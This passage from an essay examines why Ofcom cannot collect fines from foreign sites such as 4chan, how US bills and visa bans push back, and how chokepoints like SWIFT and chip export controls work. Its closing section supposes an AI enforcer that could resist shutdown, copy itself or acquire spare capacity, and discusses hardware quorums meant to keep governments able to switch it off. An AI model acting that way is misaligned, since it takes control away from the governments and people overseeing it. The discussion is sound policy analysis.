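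Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, takes the remarks to mean that Ofcom would fail. The remarks are good evidence of how an American judge might lean, but they don't bind a later court. The one about the Constitution also assumes that 4chan is right about free speech, which Contreras left open. The free speech argument may be weakest against the largest fine, because in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires many pornography sites to check visitors' ages. 4chan's better defence to that fine may be that it is penal.

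Ofcom can still issue fines after the ruling, but 4chan can ignore them, at least until Ofcom asks an American court for help. Ofcom has since renewed its demand for the £520,000, and Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

### How much Ofcom has collected

Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee in a letter on October 6, 2026 that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

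Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, appeared before a House of Commons committee. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a report of the hearing by the political blog Guido Fawkes. The blog reported that companies had paid two of 11 fines, four of the offending sites had geoblocked Britain, and three were still running unchanged. Griffiths's letter shows that 11 is the number of providers, not fines. The blog's figures also don't account for two of the nine providers that had not paid.

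Byrne describes the hearing as an admission that Ofcom's jurisdiction ends where a foreign court's begins, but the words he quotes concern only money. Dawes said that if foreign courts got in Ofcom's way, it would at some point "have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, sounded less defeated. In the official transcript (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026), he said that Ofcom would not give up when it reached the limits of the Act and might ask the government for more powers. He also said that X had changed its behaviour, and that Meta was engaging with Ofcom despite having sued it three times.

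The difference between X and 4chan is largely where they keep their assets. If a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a judgment from a British court and send bailiffs. If it does not, Ofcom has to find people and assets abroad and then persuade a foreign court to recognise the judgment. Griffiths writes that some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers reveal little. A 2019 international convention helps creditors enforce civil judgments abroad, but Katten doubts that it would help Ofcom, because it excludes administrative matters.

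The largest platforms therefore fight Ofcom in British courts, where they can lose. Meta, TikTok and X challenged its demands for data on their content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful material. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reported at the end of October that the High Court had ruled against them. Fines can also change what smaller companies do. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 and announced that the provider's site had introduced age checks.

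### Detection without collection

A fine that the enforcer cannot collect deters few people, however likely the enforcer is to catch them. For a company that is certainly breaking the rule, the expected cost is

*chance of detection × chance of collection × fine*

The table shows this cost for a fine of £500,000.

| | 2% chance of collection | 100% chance of collection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of detection | £500 | £25,000 |
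| 95% chance of detection | £9,500 | £475,000 |

An enforcer that caught nearly every foreign offender but collected 2% of its fines would deter them less than one that caught only 5% and collected every fine. If Ofcom bought an AI that could inspect all 100,000 providers every day, it would find many more breaches, but most of the new fines would go to companies its bailiffs couldn't reach.

The 2% is only a rough guide, because it is the share of the money that Ofcom has received so far, and Griffiths says that work to recover the rest has begun. Most of Ofcom's early cases also concerned small foreign sites, which are the hardest to collect from. Company staff may have personal reasons to comply as well. Katten points out that the Act could expose individuals abroad to criminal penalties, and that they might risk arrest if they travelled to Britain. The French officer of the *Lotus* faced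 the same risk when his ship docked in Constantinople.

### Blocking a site at home

In serious cases, Ofcom can also act without the help of foreign courts by asking a British court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a site in Britain, or internet providers to block it there. This applies only while the site is still breaking the rules, so a provider that geoblocks Britain or introduces age checks can leave its fine unpaid without risking a block.

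Griffiths suggests Parliament could close this gap by allowing Ofcom to seek an order for non-payment alone. He also suggests letting Ofcom extend an order to copies of a blocked site without going back to court, and act in advance against a site that has withdrawn from Britain but could easily return. Byrne expects VPNs to defeat any such block.

Containment worked for the four sites that geoblocked Britain. British users lost access, and everyone else could keep using the sites under the same rules. A court-ordered block has a similar result. Byrne says 4chan has already accepted that Britain may block it, and he concedes that Britain has the sovereign right to do so. The effect could still spread if a payment company found it simpler to drop a site everywhere than to refuse only the site's British customers.

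Byrne also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If that is right, most platforms did not try to use the protection an American court might give them. However, he is campaigning for a law against foreign regulators, which gives him a reason to make the threat sound large. He also doesn't say what the other platforms did, and some may have changed their service only in Britain.

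A foreign court can protect only a company that is willing to resist. Large platforms have the most to lose in Britain, so they have the strongest reason to comply. If they comply by changing their worldwide rules, the change will affect their foreign users before any foreign judge has had a chance to refuse enforcement.

### Laws and sanctions against regulators

The GRANITE Act, which is before both the House and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act, a House bill, would each remove the immunity that defeated 4chan's lawsuit. Americans who received orders from foreign regulators could then sue those regulators in federal court, according to the post by Byrne that Tsai quotes. Neither bill had become law by late October 2026. If either does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

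If one of them did pass, American plaintiffs would face Ofcom's problem in reverse. They could win a judgment in Washington, but Ofcom presumably keeps most of its money in Britain, where courts would have little reason to hand it over. The law might work better as a threat against regulators that have property in the United States or whose governments want to avoid a dispute.

The American government has also put pressure on individuals. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship of Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had written to Elon Musk before Musk interviewed Donald Trump. Another was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies harmful content online. Ahmed lives in the United States and sued to stop the government from detaining and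 deporting him.

A federal judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed Ahmed's case on September 8, 2026. Sarah K (2026) gives his organisation's account of the ruling in *We will not be silenced*. Preska wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but concluded that a recent appeal ruling prevented her from hearing them. The organisation then asked her to extend the order that protected him from detention in the meantime. Ahmed has no power to enforce anything, so this kind of pressure can reach people who only supply evidence or arguments to regulators. Other researchers may avoid the subject as a result.

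The United States has taken a more conventional route in a dispute over X. The European Commission fined the company €120 million for breaching the transparency rules in the Digital Services Act, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join the effort to overturn the fine. Only the EU's own courts can annul a Commission fine, so the American government is asking European judges to restrain a European regulator rather than asking American judges to ignore one. Its support adds political weight to X's case but does not let X escape the fine if it loses, because X does business in the EU and cannot easily put its income there out of reach.

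### Control through something everyone needs

An enforcer does not need a foreign court if it controls something its targets cannot do without. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called the use of such control "weaponized interdependence" in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They start from the way global networks grow. Banks, for instance, want to join the payment network that most other banks already use, so traffic comes to run through a few central hubs. A government with authority over a hub can use it in two ways:

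- It can watch what passes through the hub and learn what others are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.
- It can cut people off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

The main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. To use a hub this way, a government needs both the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. The European banks that stayed out of Iran in 2016 were responding to similar power, because they needed dollar payments.

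Advanced AI chips are another chokepoint. Chinese AI companies could previously use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

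Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese laboratory. Neither is American, and no American official can enter the building. But the Malaysian company needs American-designed chips and will need newer ones in a few years, so it has a strong reason to follow the rule even if every Malaysian court would refuse to enforce it. It might also turn away small Chinese customers because it is unsure how much computing power counts as significant.

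Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This is the company's worst-case forecast, so it is weak evidence of what the rule has done so far. Even in that case, Moonshot would keep releasing models, but the delay would affect people far from China and the United States, because developers in many countries build on the models it publishes.

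The two kinds of enforcement fail in different ways.

| | Ofcom's fines | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| What the target stands to lose | Money, if the enforcer can collect it | Supplies it needs to operate |
| Whose help the enforcer needs | Courts where the target keeps its assets | Companies that make or sell the chips |
| How a target can resist | Keep its assets out of Britain | Find or build a substitute |
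| How another government can help it | Refuse to enforce the fine | Support a rival supplier, or threaten to withhold something in return |

A court needs only one judgment to refuse to enforce a fine, but building a rival chip industry takes many years and a lot of money. Retaliation can be faster if the other government controls a chokepoint of its own. In October 2025, China announced strict new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The White House said in a fact sheet the next month that China would suspend those controls, and that the United States would suspend for a year a rule extending its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The deal covered other matters too, so the rare earths may not have been the only reason for the American concession.

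### Which kind an AI enforcer would resemble

An AI that only found violations and issued fines would, like Ofcom, depend on courts to collect the fines. A foreign court could stop the AI as easily as it could stop a human regulator.

An AI that controlled access to payments, cloud computing or chips would be closer to the chip controls. It could monitor everyone who used the service and cut off violators immediately, wherever they were. The proposed AI chips that run only certified agents would work this way. A narrow mandate would only partly reassure outsiders, because the AI's operators could later add other rules and enforce them with the same power to cut off access.

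The night watchman could act by itself, so a foreign judge's refusal to cooperate would not stop it. Sanctions on individuals would not work well either. A government can refuse a visa to an official, but an AI does not travel or have a career to protect. The government could still pressure the people who run the AI, provided they could change what it did.

Governments might be able to push such a system back because it would need data centres, electricity and replacement chips, all of which would be in some country's territory. They could preserve this dependence by dividing the hardware among themselves. Suppose five countries each host one site, and the AI needs at least three sites to operate. Any three governments could then stop the AI by switching off their sites, but one or two could not, so a single aggressor would be unable to disable the peacekeeper before an invasion.

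Host governments could shut the AI down only if it could not copy itself elsewhere or learn to run on less hardware. The night watchman's duty to resist unauthorised shutdown would make that harder to guarantee, because it gives the AI a reason to acquire spare capacity. The governments would also have to act before the AI could stop them, and a system able to prevent an invasion might well be able to keep a power station running.

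Countries outside the arrangement would have no site to switch off. Their best protection would be to keep their own payment systems, chip factories and communications, so that the AI could not cut them off from all three at once. They would have to build these in advance, since an AI could close a chokepoint in seconds. The expense would be another effect of the enforcer outside its domain, even if those countries never changed their conduct to fit its rules.
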